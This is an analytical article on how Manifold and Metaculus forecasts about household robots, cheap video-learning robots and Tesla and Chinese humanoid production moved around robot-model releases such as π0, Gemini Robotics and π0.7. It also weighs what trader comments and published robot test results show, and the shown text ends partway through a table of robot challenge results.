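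The word "complete" could matter a lot. The criteria group the chores under six headings: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets. If each heading is one chore, a robot can skip only one, so a robot that doesn't cook must handle all the others, including both plants and pets. If each job under a heading counts separately, a robot that vacuums, sweeps, mops, dusts and waters the plants might be enough. The wording favours the stricter reading, but a trader who assumes the looser one should pay far more for YES.

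The failure limit is also less demanding than it sounds. A robot that did five chores a day and failed at 5% of them would need help nearly one day in four (1 − 0.95⁵). Epoch AI finds that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so the time limit of five times as long as a person is within the current range.

### From 40% to 67% and back

Most of the prices below come from dated copies of the market's page, but the one for August 2024 is based on a trader's later remark that the price "Went from 40 to 60 percent". The "drift alone" column gives the price expected from the previous row if time had passed without news or success, assuming a constant hazard rate. The last column is the yearly hazard rate λ that each price implies.

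| Date | Price of YES | Drift alone | Traders | Mana traded | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 40% | | | | 0.09 |
| 17 January 2025 | 67% | 37% | 560 | 260,000 | 0.22 |
| 12 July 2025 | 52% | 63% | 599 | 390,000 | 0.16 |
| 24 November 2025 | 53% | 49% | 636 | 540,000 | 0.18 |
| 16 December 2025 | 49% | 52% | 640 | 540,000 | 0.17 |

The implied rate more than doubled between August 2024 and January 2025, and Physical Intelligence announced π0 about halfway through that period. No dated price survives from the months between, but the order of the comments in Manifold's older and January copies suggests roughly when the rise began. A trader linked to the announcement of Figure 02, a humanoid that Figure introduced on 6 August. Another trader then offered to buy YES at 40%, and someone bought it at 49%. Then a trader remarked that the price had been a "pretty constant"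 50%, with 496 people in the market. No one mentioned o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and replaced in early December, until after that remark.

The first ten points of the rise therefore probably came before π0's announcement or within about five weeks of it. None of the comments mentions π0. Broader AI news explains the rest of the rise at least as well as π0 does, because Metaculus's forecast date for general AI also moved much closer that winter, after OpenAI announced o3.

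Limit orders may have delayed the market's response to any of this news. A limit order is an offer to buy only at a stated price or better, and it absorbs trades that would otherwise move the price. While the price stayed near 50%, one trader mentioned more than 10,000 mana of YES orders in the 40s, and another had an order for 8,000 mana of NO at 55%. These orders kept the price in a narrow range, and anyone impressed by a new robot had to spend a lot of mana to push it above 55%.

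The size of this effect can be estimated from Manifold's July copy, which shows 13,000 mana beside the trading volume, apparently the pool's liquidity. If the pool held 13,000 YES shares and 13,000 NO shares and kept the product of the two counts constant, about 2,900 mana would raise the price from 50% to 60%. Manifold's December copy shows a new order for 10,000 mana of YES at 46%. In a pool of the same size with no orders, a seller could have pushed the price from 49% to 46% with about 800 mana. Filling that order would have taken another 11,700 mana.

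### How much of the fall was time drift

Without news or success, the 67% of 17 January 2025 should have declined by 16 December to

P = 1 − (1 − 0.67)^(1477/1810) ≈ 0.595

where 1,810 and 1,477 are the days left until the deadline. The actual price was 49%, so time drift accounts for 7 or 8 of the 18 points lost, and the other 10 or 11 need another cause.

Nearly all of that unexplained fall came before 12 July. From July to December the price fell from 52% to 49%, almost exactly what drift would produce. So traders lost confidence in the same months that Physical Intelligence published π0's weights and released π0.5, and Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics and its on-device version. Either those releases disappointed traders or something else outweighed them.

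As with the date questions, assuming a constant hazard probably overstates the drift. If traders had seen only a 2% chance that a robot would qualify in those eleven months, the price without news would have been 66%, and drift would leave nearly 17 of the 18 points unexplained.

The most likely explanation is that people became less optimistic about AI in general. Metaculus forecasts a date for general AI, which can be converted into a rough probability for the same deadline by assuming that the probability is spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. On that basis, the chance of general AI before 2030 fell from about 48% on 22 February 2025 to about 32% at the end of October. Drift alone would have lowered it to about 43%, so it doesn't explain the other 11 points, and the unexplained fall on the household market was about as large. The forecast date for weak general AI also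 moved later over the same period, if the provisional February reading is right.

Measuring from August 2024 gives the opposite impression. Drift alone would have lowered the price from 40% to about 32% by December 2025, but the actual price was 17 points higher than that. Judging by one trader's memory, people ended 2025 more hopeful about household robots than before π0, though much less hopeful than in January. The January price may have been too high.

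No reading from 2026 survives for this market, so it provides no evidence about π0.7, Gemini Robotics 2 or Gemini Robotics 2.5.

### Cooking and making coffee

A stricter household test is cooking in unfamiliar kitchens. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* resolves the same way as a Metaculus question and has a deadline of 1 January 2030. The robot must prepare at least 20 non-trivial dishes, work in at least three kitchens that were not in its training, and fail no more than 1% of the time. The price was 28% on 24 May 2025 and 24% on 13 September, according to a later copy from Manifold. Drift accounts for less than two of the four points. Only one trader joined and only about 30 mana was traded between the two copies, so the rest of the fall could easily reflect one person's opinion.

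The only surviving Manifold reading of this kind from 2026 is for a much easier task. *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and the ingredients, and make a cup of coffee before 2029. The probability was 73% on 9 May 2026, with 22 traders. That was 23 days after Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a useful time for a follow-up reading, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

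Human operators complicate all such questions. In October 2025 the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home. The creator of Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* ruled that NEO didn't count because a person controls it remotely most of the time. A product launch can therefore look like progress towards a deadline even when the robot wouldn't qualify.

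### A robot under $20,000 that learns from video

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* requires a robot that is on sale for less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Most of the readings come from the sidebars of Metaculus pages, which display forecasts for similar questions. The pages include Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) and Haiku's *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (2025).

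| Date | Community prediction | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | 48% | 52 | Metaculus |
| 20 October 2025 | 41.9% | 70 | Metaculus |
| 22 October 2025 | 45% | 71 | Metaculus |
| About 24 October 2025 | 45% | 72 | Metaculus |
| 23 November 2025 | 50% | 82 | Haiku |
| 21 July 2026 | 74% | 112 | Metaculus |

Gemini Robotics 1.5 was released on 25 September 2025. The forecast fell by six points between a reading one week before the release and another 25 days after it. Eighteen people joined between those readings, and if they made the 18 newest forecasts, they had about 73% of the weight. The fall may therefore reflect the newcomers' views more than any news about the robot. The forecast then rose by three points between 20 and 22 October, when one more person joined, so a change of a few points means little here.

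The readings around the 17 November release of π\*0.6 are also close together. The forecast rose by five points between 24 October and 23 November. During that time, NEO went on sale and ten more forecasters joined, who could have had nearly half the weight in the forecast.

The jump from 50% to 74% is much larger than this noise. Drift alone would have lowered the forecast to about 44%, so members had become about 30 points more optimistic than the passage of time would suggest. But the two readings are eight months apart, and a lot of other news came out in that period besides π0.7. The 30 newcomers could have had 82% of the weight by July.

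General optimism explains some of the rise. The general-AI forecast, converted to a probability for the same deadline, rose from about 32% at the end of October 2025 to about 42% in the 2026 listing, whose date is uncertain. The probability on the robot question rose by more than twice as much.

To separate the effects of price and ability, let c be the chance that a company sells a general-purpose robot that learns from video before 2030, and let p be the chance that such a robot costs less than $20,000. The forecast is then:

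P = c × p

If members had thought both conditions about equally likely in November 2025, c and p would each have been about 0.7. Becoming certain of one would have raised the forecast only to about 70%, so to reach 74% they would have had to become more confident of both. If members already considered a low price nearly certain, with p at 0.95, c must have risen from about 0.53 to 0.78.

The second case seems closer to the truth, because cheap robots already existed. The members' list of factors mentions that many humanoids cost less than $20,000. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* reports that the company Weave had introduced a home robot for about $8,000. It also gives Elon Musk's target price for Tesla's Optimus humanoid as $20,000 to $30,000, which would be too expensive. A headline in Fortune's *Home robots* describes a humanoid that does chores but "still needs help",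 and its price of $20,000 would narrowly miss the limit.

The rise therefore more likely came from the robots' ability, or at least from how members interpret "capable of learning new tasks via video". A company could advertise a cheap robot with this feature long before it worked reliably. If members expect Metaculus to accept the advertisement, price news and marketing could move the forecast even if VLAs don't improve.

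The July 2026 reading dates from nine days before Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. It would be a good baseline for measuring the release's effect on the forecast, but no later reading is available for comparison.

### Tesla's first thousand humanoids

A production question should depend less on robot software. *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* resolves YES if credible reports indicate that Tesla has made at least 1,000 humanoids of the same model before 2028. The fine print in Metaculus's copy requires each robot to have two arms and two legs and be able to walk, pick things up and carry them. Each must also perform tasks using AI, without a person directly controlling it. Tesla doesn't have to sell any of them.

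The community prediction was 10% on about 11 June 2025. The middle half of forecasts ran from 5% to 30%, and the mean was 24%, so a minority of forecasters gave probabilities well above the median. The prediction was 8% on 18 September and 18% on 20 October, with 161 forecasters both times. Metaculus's copy with 162 forecasters shows a 15-point weekly change. With 18% as the starting point, this must have been a rise to 33% between 20 and 31 October.

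No major VLA came out that week, but Tesla published its quarterly results on 22 October. According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company was installing its first production lines for Optimus "in anticipation of volume production". Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that Musk said on the call that Tesla planned to unveil the third version of Optimus in February or March 2026 and to have a line capable of a million robots a year by the end of 2026. Such a line would make more than 1,000 robots in its first day at full speed, so anyone who believed even a small part of the plan had reason to raise their forecast.

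In June, a forecast of 30% was at the 75th percentile. If 33% was at about the 70th percentile in October, only about eight members could have moved the median to 33% by submitting new, higher forecasts. A single newcomer, with about 4% of the weight, probably couldn't have moved it that far.

The rise also removed an inconsistency between two forecasts. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus's question about when US consumers will be able to buy a Tesla robot implied a chance of about 30% that sales would start before 2028. Less than three weeks later, the forecast chance that Tesla would build at least 1,000 robots by the same date was 8%. Tesla could start selling robots before building that many, but forecasters can hardly have expected that in most cases. One member had pointed out a similar gap in the comments on the production question, which stood at 11% while a related question stood at 30%.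 By 20 October, the consumer question implied 31%, so the production forecast's later rise to 33% brought the two into line. The results may have mainly prompted members to revisit a forecast that was already too low.

Members had good reason to distrust Musk's schedule. Electrek cites his January 2025 prediction of about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, which Tesla missed entirely. A year later, Musk admitted that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. That month, Fortune (2026) quoted his warning that early production would be "agonizingly slow", and Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) reported his new promise to sell humanoids by the end of 2027.

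In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla said the Fremont line was under construction and that it expected production there later that year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. At 300 a week, Tesla would make 1,000 robots in less than a month, so the number alone should no longer be an obstacle. The 8% probability from September 2025 now looks much too low.

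The question's wording may still be an obstacle. Lambert adds that Tesla programs its factory robots for specific tasks and keeps them in supervised areas, so a strict reader could deny that they work autonomously. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla plans to ship robots to customers in 2027, at first for industrial use. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gave the latest date for large-scale production, about a year after the date Musk had given for the million-unit line. The consumer question could therefore stay open well after Tesla has built its first thousand robots. No probabilities from 2026 survive for either question.

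Manifold's traders had been far more optimistic about Tesla. On 27 February 2025, the market *Will Tesla sell >$1B of humanoid robots by 2030?* was at 81%, with 58 traders. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, $1 billion in sales would require about 33,000 to 50,000 robots. The deadline is later than the Metaculus question's, but Tesla would also have to find customers for at least 33 times as many robots.

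### Chinese production and sales to households

Forecasters were almost certain that Chinese companies would mass-produce humanoid robots by the end of 2025, but doubted that Tesla could do so by the end of 2027. The community prediction for the Chinese companies was 95% on both 18 September and 22 October 2025, while the number of forecasters grew from 124 to 140. Gemini Robotics 1.5 came out between those dates, but the forecast couldn't have risen by more than five points, however impressed forecasters were.

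Forecasters based their confidence on factory plans. In April 2025, *China robotics firms ramp up humanoid mass production* (Ngo, 2025) reported that six of China's 11 main humanoid makers were aiming to produce more than 1,000 robots. By the end of the year, AgiBot had delivered 5,168, Unitree 4,200 and UBTECH 1,000, according to asiabits' *This is how many humanoid robots China delivered in 2025*.

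Metaculus scheduled the question to resolve on 1 January 2026, but the surviving copies are from before that date and don't include the criteria. If the standard was 1,000 robots of one model, as it was for Tesla, the delivery figures point to YES, provided the robots were autonomous enough. The answer is less obvious under a more ordinary meaning of mass production. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners as saying that companies couldn't really reach mass production while the uses for humanoids were so limited.

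Metaculus asks forecasters how many humanoid robots people worldwide will have bought for housework before 2031. When an earlier version of the question closed on 21 November 2024, the median in Metaculus's copy was 4.7 million, with quartiles of 1.6 million and 11.3 million. The median fell by about a quarter during a year of VLA releases, to 3.47 million on 22 October 2025, but this change is small compared with the spread of forecasts. The number of forecasters grew from 17 to 23, and if the later version kept the original forecasts, the six newest forecasters had about 57% of the weight.

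The question opened on 30 October 2024, one day before Physical Intelligence announced π0. Comparing a reading from its first day with one from a few weeks later could have shown whether π0 changed expected sales. The November reading alone shows only what 17 people thought three weeks after the announcement.

Even the lower median requires very fast growth. The three Chinese makers delivered about 10,400 humanoids in 2025. To go from that level to a total of 3.47 million by the end of 2030, sales would have to almost triple every year. This also assumes that every robot goes to a household, but many now go to laboratories, factories and shows.

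### Company announcements compared with model releases

The Tesla results preceded the fastest rise in any of these forecasts:

| News | Question | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 31 October 2024 | Household robot | About 40%, August | 67%, 17 January | +27 |
| Gemini Robotics, 12 March 2025 | Household robot | 67%, 17 January | 52%, 12 July | −15 |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, 25 September 2025 | $20,000 robot | 48%, 18 September | 41.9%, 20 October | −6 |
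| Gemini Robotics 1.5, 25 September 2025 | Tesla production | 8%, 18 September | 18%, 20 October | +10 |
| Tesla results, 22 October 2025 | Tesla production | 18%, 20 October | 33%, by 31 October | +15 |
| Tesla results, 22 October 2025 | $20,000 robot | 41.9%, 20 October | 45%, about 24 October | +3 |
| π\*0.6, 17 November 2025 | $20,000 robot | 45%, about 24 October | 50%, 23 November | +5 |
| π0.7, 16 April 2026 | $20,000 robot | 50%, 23 November | 74%, 21 July | +24 |

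Only the readings around Gemini Robotics 1.5, the Tesla results and π\*0.6 are close enough together to show much about how quickly forecasts moved. Of these three events, the Tesla results were followed by by far the largest change. The larger changes around π0 and π0.7 took place over five and eight months, respectively. The surviving readings would be the same if most of the 24-point rise had come in the week after π0.7, so they can't show that forecasts respond slowly to model releases.

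Another reason for caution is that the Tesla forecast rose ten points before the results, so some of the next 15 points might have come without any announcement. The earlier rise coincided with the release of Gemini Robotics 1.5, but a Google model for other companies' robots shouldn't have more than doubled the chance that Tesla would fill a production line. Members may have been anticipating the earnings call or correcting the mismatch with the consumer question.

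The comparison is also uneven, because Tesla's results were directly about what the production question counts, while a VLA release is at least one step further from a robot that cleans a house. A fairer test is how company announcements moved a question about ability, and the household market allows a rough version. Figure introduced its Figure 03 humanoid in October 2025 with a video of household chores, and 1X opened orders for NEO later that month. The market price was 52% in July and 53% in late November, only four points above what drift would predict. Gemini Robotics 1.5 and π\*0.6 came out in the same period, so the humanoid announcements and model releases together account for at most a small rise, which had disappeared by mid-December.

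## What forecasters said changed their minds

On two Metaculus questions, members list Physical Intelligence's π0.7 as a reason to expect capable robots sooner. One is about when commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer, and the other is about whether a robot that learns from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. These entries are the most direct evidence that a VLA influenced a forecast. Comments on other robot questions are mostly about particular humanoids and whether to believe their makers.

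### Key factors on Metaculus

Metaculus question pages list reasons that members submit, called key factors. Each is a short statement or a link, with a label for its expected effect. The labels are "Hastens" and "Delays" on a date question, and "Increases Likelihood" and "Decreases Likelihood" on a deadline question. Other members can rate how significant each factor is.

Metaculus probably added its key factors feature in spring 2025. A long review of new features up to early February doesn't mention it (Metaculus, 2025), and *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* called it new on 5 May (christian, 2025). Members therefore couldn't have listed RT-2 or π0 as key factors when those models came out, so the models' absence from later lists is only weak evidence that they didn't change forecasters' minds.

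A key factor shows that at least one person considered something relevant, but not that anyone changed a forecast because of it. A high rating is somewhat better evidence of a change, but members can rate an argument as important even if they accounted for it in their forecasts long ago.

Some people also write key factors to win money. In the rules for a student contest in late 2025, Metaculus (2025) set aside $3,000 of a $10,000 prize pool for comments that included them. The judges looked for qualities such as clarity, substance and usefulness to decision-makers, and a comment could have all three even if the student had never revised a forecast. One student wrote 13 of the 24 winning comments, according to the list of winners from RAND, the research organisation that sponsored the contest. The contest's questions covered subjects such as coups and nuclear tests, but one keen member could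 just as easily write most of the factors on a robot question with 19 forecasters.

Language models, not forecasters, may have written a few of the factors. Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* proposes using language models to fill in "reasonable defaults" on questions that get little traffic, because people find it easier to dispute an argument than to write one. It is unclear whether Metaculus did this on any of the robot questions.

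In August 2024, the same employee announced a feature that comes closer to recording a change of mind, a "Changed my mind" button that members can press on a persuasive comment (*christian's Quick takes*, a thread begun in 2023). A count of those presses still wouldn't show the direction of the change. One of the announcement's examples is a comment so clearly wrong that readers move their forecasts the opposite way.

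### The factors that name a robot model

Metaculus shows four top factors on the computer question, three labelled "Hastens" and one labelled "Delays". Two of the "Hastens" factors are links to releases from April 2026, π0.7 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The third is that computers have standardised components, which should make it easier for a robot to apply what it learned on one machine to the next. The "Delays" factor is the difficulty of working to the millimetre with several components at once.

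The two links each have a title, a website and a date, but no argument. That makes the link to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 hard to interpret, because the model does reasoning and doesn't move the arm. The member who added the link may think that planning is part of what holds robots back, or may not have distinguished the model from a VLA.

π0.7 is also on the list for the $20,000 robot, in tenth place out of 14. If Metaculus puts the highest-rated factors first, members thought it less important than Chinese government support, falling prices and general progress in learning from video. Six of the 14 factors are about what robots can learn or do, and all but one of those six, including π0.7, are reasons for optimism. Four others are about low prices or Chinese production. This gives some support to the idea that better robots, and not just cheaper ones, lay behind the rise from 50% to 74% between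 November 2025 and July 2026.

The list is weak support because it mixes old reasons with new ones. The member who described 1X's NEO as a "prototype" probably did so before 1X began taking orders in October 2025, when the forecast was still below 50%. Only the π0.7 entry has a date. Somebody must have added it after 16 April 2026, during the eight months in which the forecast rose, but that person could have been a newcomer explaining a first forecast.

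The labels on this question are also unreliable. Thirteen of the 14 factors are labeled "Increases Likelihood", including one about actuator reliability and safety certification delaying adoption, which should surely decrease it. Uncertainty about the resolution criteria has the same label, which makes sense only if members expect a lenient ruling. Anyone who counted the labels would conclude that members saw almost no obstacles.

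The entries for π0.7 on the two questions have identical titles, and one person could have added both in a minute. The factors visible on the general-AI question in December 2026 don't mention robots, even though the question includes a model-car test. Members apparently treat it as a question about AI in general, which is another reason to doubt that robot releases moved its predicted date.

### What Manifold's traders cited

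Traders on Manifold's household-robot market posted links about humanoid robots. In response to the announcement of Figure 02 in August 2024, one trader wrote that a household robot was not far away. Another later linked to 1X's YouTube channel and called a price of 60% "way too low".

In the reply to the 1X link, in Manifold's copy of November 2025, a sceptical trader said teasers and laboratory demonstrations proved only engineering talent, investment and marketing. To change the trader's mind, a robot would have to perform well in "arbitrary, unexpected, or adversarial environments". Even so, the trader didn't necessarily consider 60% too high, because about four and a half years remained and AI might by then be helping to speed up its own development.

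Four and a half years before the deadline is mid-2025, and the price had already fallen to 52% by 12 July, so the exchange probably took place in the spring or early summer. Physical Intelligence had announced π0.5 on 22 April, and its main selling point was that it could clean unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. This was close to what the trader wanted, but neither of them mentioned it. They may not have heard of π0.5, or the sceptic may have distrusted Physical Intelligence's videos as much as 1X's.

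A similar argument followed the release of Figure 03. One trader posted the company's video as evidence that the robot now had almost all the required skills, and thought ironing was the only laundry task still missing. Another replied that Figure could have arranged the room, trained the robot for those exact tasks and filmed several takes. A third wrote that "last mile problems are a real thing", meaning that the final few per cent of reliability can take much longer than the early progress. The sceptics have the stronger argument, because the market requires a failure rate of 5% or less and an edited video doesn't show how often the robot fails.

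A trader who called the language model o1-preview "extraordinary" thought that models able to run a household robot probably already existed, and put the chance of a working robot within about a year at 50%. However, the trader expected it to be a laboratory machine costing $1 million to run, and considered 2030 unrealistic for anything more practical because it would need spare parts and repair shops.

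Someone asked why the price had risen since August 2024. The question appears at the top of the copy of the Manifold page made on 17 January 2025, and it was still unanswered in the copy made ten months later.

### Is software the only bottleneck?

Traders in the thread mainly disagree about what stops robots from doing housework today. One thinks software is the only bottleneck, arguing that the arms and hands must be good enough because a person operating a robot remotely can already do nearly all the chores. The trader compares this to self-driving cars, which are physically as capable as other cars but have software that drives worse than a person. If this is right, the price should react strongly to a better VLA, because it would remove the main obstacle.

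Another trader considers software almost irrelevant. A robot arm has several actuators, the motors or similar parts that move its joints, and each one carries the next. The trader says nobody has built a home device with even two or three actuators in series that is as reliable as an ordinary appliance. A VLA release would not fix the dirty sensors, worn grippers and damaged cables that make robots break down, or the airborne grease in a kitchen.

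The two traders are partly describing robots with different levels of reliability. Under the market's rules, a robot can fail at one chore in 20. Someone who expected a robot to do five chores a day for five years without a repair, as with a good washing machine, would expect at most one failure in about 9,100 chores. A cable that came loose every 100 chores would ruin a commercial product, but it would add only one percentage point to the failure rate, and the market's limit is five percent.

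The software argument is therefore stronger for this market. Wear still matters somewhat, because the evidence has to come from real homes with satisfied users, and a robot that often needed repair would satisfy few of them. Remote operation shows that the hardware can complete a chore while a person watches and corrects every movement, but it doesn't show how soon software will be able to do the same. By the trader's own account, poor software was enough to hold back self-driving cars.

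The order of the comments suggests that this exchange took place before August 2024, and so before π0. By the time of Figure 03, the traders' doubts were mostly about whether a company's video proved anything. π0 and its successors may have made the software look more convincing, but the later comments may simply come from different people.

Several traders disagreed more about how to interpret the question than about robots. One wanted a price limit equal to the cost of hiring a person for five years, and predicted that businesses would take the entire supply of robots for decades before any reached homes. Others pointed out that the criteria mention no price and don't require a sale. A trader then argued that "satisfaction among users" implies that people can at least lease the robot, and someone replied that a few selected customers would be enough. Anyone persuaded by that reply had a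 reason to buy YES, even without new information about robots.

### Doubts about Tesla's schedule and its demonstrations

Members who commented on Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end* wrote mostly about whether to trust the company. In July 2024, one member forecast 99.9% because Elon Musk had said that Tesla aimed to have 1,000 or more robots working in its factories in 2025. Left unchanged, that forecast would gain about 100 points if Tesla succeeded and lose about 897 if it didn't. The reply "Musk says a lot of things" got 12 votes, more than any other comment on the question.

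Another member answered that Musk could be two years late and the question would still resolve YES. Someone replied that he had often been later than that. The two-year argument has held up well so far, given how many robots Tesla was reportedly making by August 2026.

One member treated a lack of news as evidence, the same reasoning that produces time drift. Tesla had said in June 2024 that two robots were in its factories. In late September, the member reasoned that they would have heard more by then if the numbers were growing exponentially. They forecast 21%, which they noted was optimistic compared with the community's forecast.

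Other members gave reasons that had little to do with robot software. One forecast 72% because of better batteries, and another forecast 1%, citing Tesla's history of delays and weak demand for clumsy robots. A comment from 2025 quoted a Chinese robotics scientist who expected tariffs to put the production plan on hold.

The doubt most relevant to VLAs was about remote operation. One member suspected that unseen people were controlling some of the prototypes, because Musk wouldn't call them autonomous on stage. The resolution criteria exclude remotely operated robots, so the question's outcome could depend on whether the member was right.

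Forecasters draw different conclusions from remote operation. The trader on the household market took it as proof that the hardware was ready, while the member discussing Tesla thought it suggested that the software wasn't. On the $20,000 question, the only factor marked as lowering the probability is that complex learning needs remote operation. All of them could be right, and if so, a VLA that replaced the operator should move all three forecasts.

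### No comments on RT-2, π0 or Gemini Robotics

None of the comments in Manifold's household thread up to November 2025, or in the Tesla thread up to June 2025, names RT-2, π0 or Gemini Robotics. RT-2's absence is unsurprising because the Tesla question opened six months after the model's release, and the earliest household comment with a reliable date is from a year after the release. The absence of π0 and Gemini Robotics is more informative because both threads were open when those models came out.

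Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, the best-timed case, on 25 September 2025. The number in the link to the Figure 03 video dates that post to 9 October, so traders discussing robot news within weeks of a major VLA release were arguing about a different robot. But Figure controls its humanoids with Helix, its own VLA, so anyone impressed by the video was responding to a VLA's work, even though they didn't name the model. People who follow robots through videos probably notice the robot and the chore, and have no reason to look up the model.

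Very few forecasters write comments. The Tesla question had 151 forecasters but only 24 comments, five of which were about getting the question approved. On Manifold, traders who think a new model matters do best to buy shares before telling anyone, and those who already own YES shares gain if an exciting video persuades others to buy. The links in the thread may therefore have been posted to promote positions that traders already held, and the traders who moved the price may not have commented at all.

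The Metaculus member who reacted to Gato in 2022 gave much better evidence than this by naming the model, giving a date before and after it, and explaining which doubt it had removed. No comment in these threads does that for a VLA. Metaculus can display a member's forecast beside a comment, so even two short comments by the same person, one before a release and one after, would show how far that person's forecast had moved.

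## Whether the released robots came closer to what the questions require

A robot release should change a forecast only as far as it bears on what the question requires. Most of the skill questions depend on one of three abilities: assembling a kit like the model Ferrari, doing household chores with at most 5% failures, or learning a new task from video. Developers have published experiments relevant to all three, and the results improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. However, these results are better evidence that a robot can do a task than of how often it succeeds.

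### RT-2 recognised more but moved no better

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials of RT-2 and several other systems. The most useful comparison is with RT-1, an earlier and much smaller model trained on the same robot data but not pretrained on web images and text. The two did equally well on more than 200 tasks like those in the training data, but RT-2 did better when the researchers changed the objects, the background or the room.

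| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, easy and hard | 31% and 43% | 70% and 62% |
| New backgrounds, easy and hard | 71% and 9% | 96% and 48% |
| New rooms, easy and hard | 26% and 14% | 63% and 35% |
| Average over all new conditions | 32% | 62% |
| New kinds of instruction | 17% | 60% |

The last row covers instructions that need knowledge from outside the robot data, such as moving a banana "near the sum of two plus one" or moving a drink to the person with glasses. The researchers gave each instruction five times and ran the competing models one after another under the same conditions.

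The RT-2 paper also reports tests of where the gain came from. A version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters and no pretraining succeeded in 9% of trials in new conditions. Starting from a pretrained network raised that to 42%, and mixing web data into the robot training added only two more percentage points. In the largest version, the mixing added about ten points.

These are big gains in recognising things, and most of the tasks involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere. RT-2 did badly at folding a towel, wiping, and grasping an object by its handle. In one test it pushed a pen, which rolled off the table. In July 2023, forecasters had little reason to change their estimates of when a robot would do the laundry.

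### Laundry, unfamiliar homes and small samples

Black and colleagues tested π0 on much harder manual work. Without extra training, the base model scored nearly perfectly on folding a shirt that started out flat and on clearing an easy table. The researchers then trained it further, on 5 to more than 100 hours of data per task, and tested it on jobs lasting 5 to 20 minutes. It had to fold crumpled clothes from a bin, clear a cluttered lunch table, build a cardboard box and pack six eggs into a carton. It averaged more than half the maximum score on every task.

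However, the scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. A robot that put half the dishes and rubbish in the right places scored 0.5, so it could average 0.5 without ever finishing the task. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not perform every task reliably.

They also made only ten attempts at each task. A robot that fails 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of ten successes in a row (0.8¹⁰). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than 5%, a tester who sees no failures needs n attempts, where

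0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59, so ten successful attempts can show that a robot has learned to fold clothes but not that it would pass the household test.

According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes that were not in that data. It did nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. This result bears directly on household forecasts, because a robot that needed new training in every home would be of little use.

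The evidence on Google's models is thinner. Robots running Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged in cables and kept working through physical disturbances that would have troubled a fixed program. Rivière and Denain also describe a Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes about four times more slowly than a person. It succeeded 70% of the time in an easy set-up after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time in a messy one after 3,000. Laces are a fair stand-in for the model Ferrari's fuel lines, so these rates suggest that robots would struggle with the car.

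### What π\*0.6 and π0.7 added

Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6 in November 2025 as a way to use reinforcement learning to raise success rates and throughput. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it can rise while reliability falls. For example, a robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds at 90% of them has 18 successes, while one that makes 30 attempts and succeeds at 80% has 24. A laundry business might prefer the second robot, but its 20% failure rate would be further from the household market's limit of 5%.

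Each π\*0.6 model specialized in one job, such as making espresso, building boxes or folding laundry. Ai and colleagues compared these specialists with π0.7, a single model with no extra training for any of the jobs. π0.7 roughly matched them on success and had higher throughput at building boxes and on the harder laundry task.

Earlier models learned mostly from good demonstrations, because a model trained on a mixture of good and bad ones tends to average them. Ai and colleagues kept the bad ones and labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time, so the model can learn from failures without copying them. When the researchers left out the labels, or the recordings of earlier models at work, performance fell on every task they compared.

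Some of those recordings came from the π\*0.6 specialists, so π0.7 had trained on examples of these jobs from the same models it matched. Replacing several models with one is still a gain in generality, but it doesn't show that π0.7 can make espresso without being trained to.

π0.7 was also tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 did. After training on data in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, it could do the reverse when asked. On a pair of longer, heavier arms that had never folded laundry, it folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with those arms.

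π0.7 also put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job absent from its training, while a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use the recorded coaching to train a second, planning model that gave the instructions instead. They admit that it is hard to measure how new a test instruction really is when the training data are so broad.

### Benjie Holson's Olympics

Companies usually choose the tasks they demonstrate, so a list written by an outsider is better evidence. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 everyday challenges with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

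Physical Intelligence describes its attempts in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (22 December 2025). It trained a separate model based on π0.6 for each task, most with under nine hours of data.

| Event | Done within the rules | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | |
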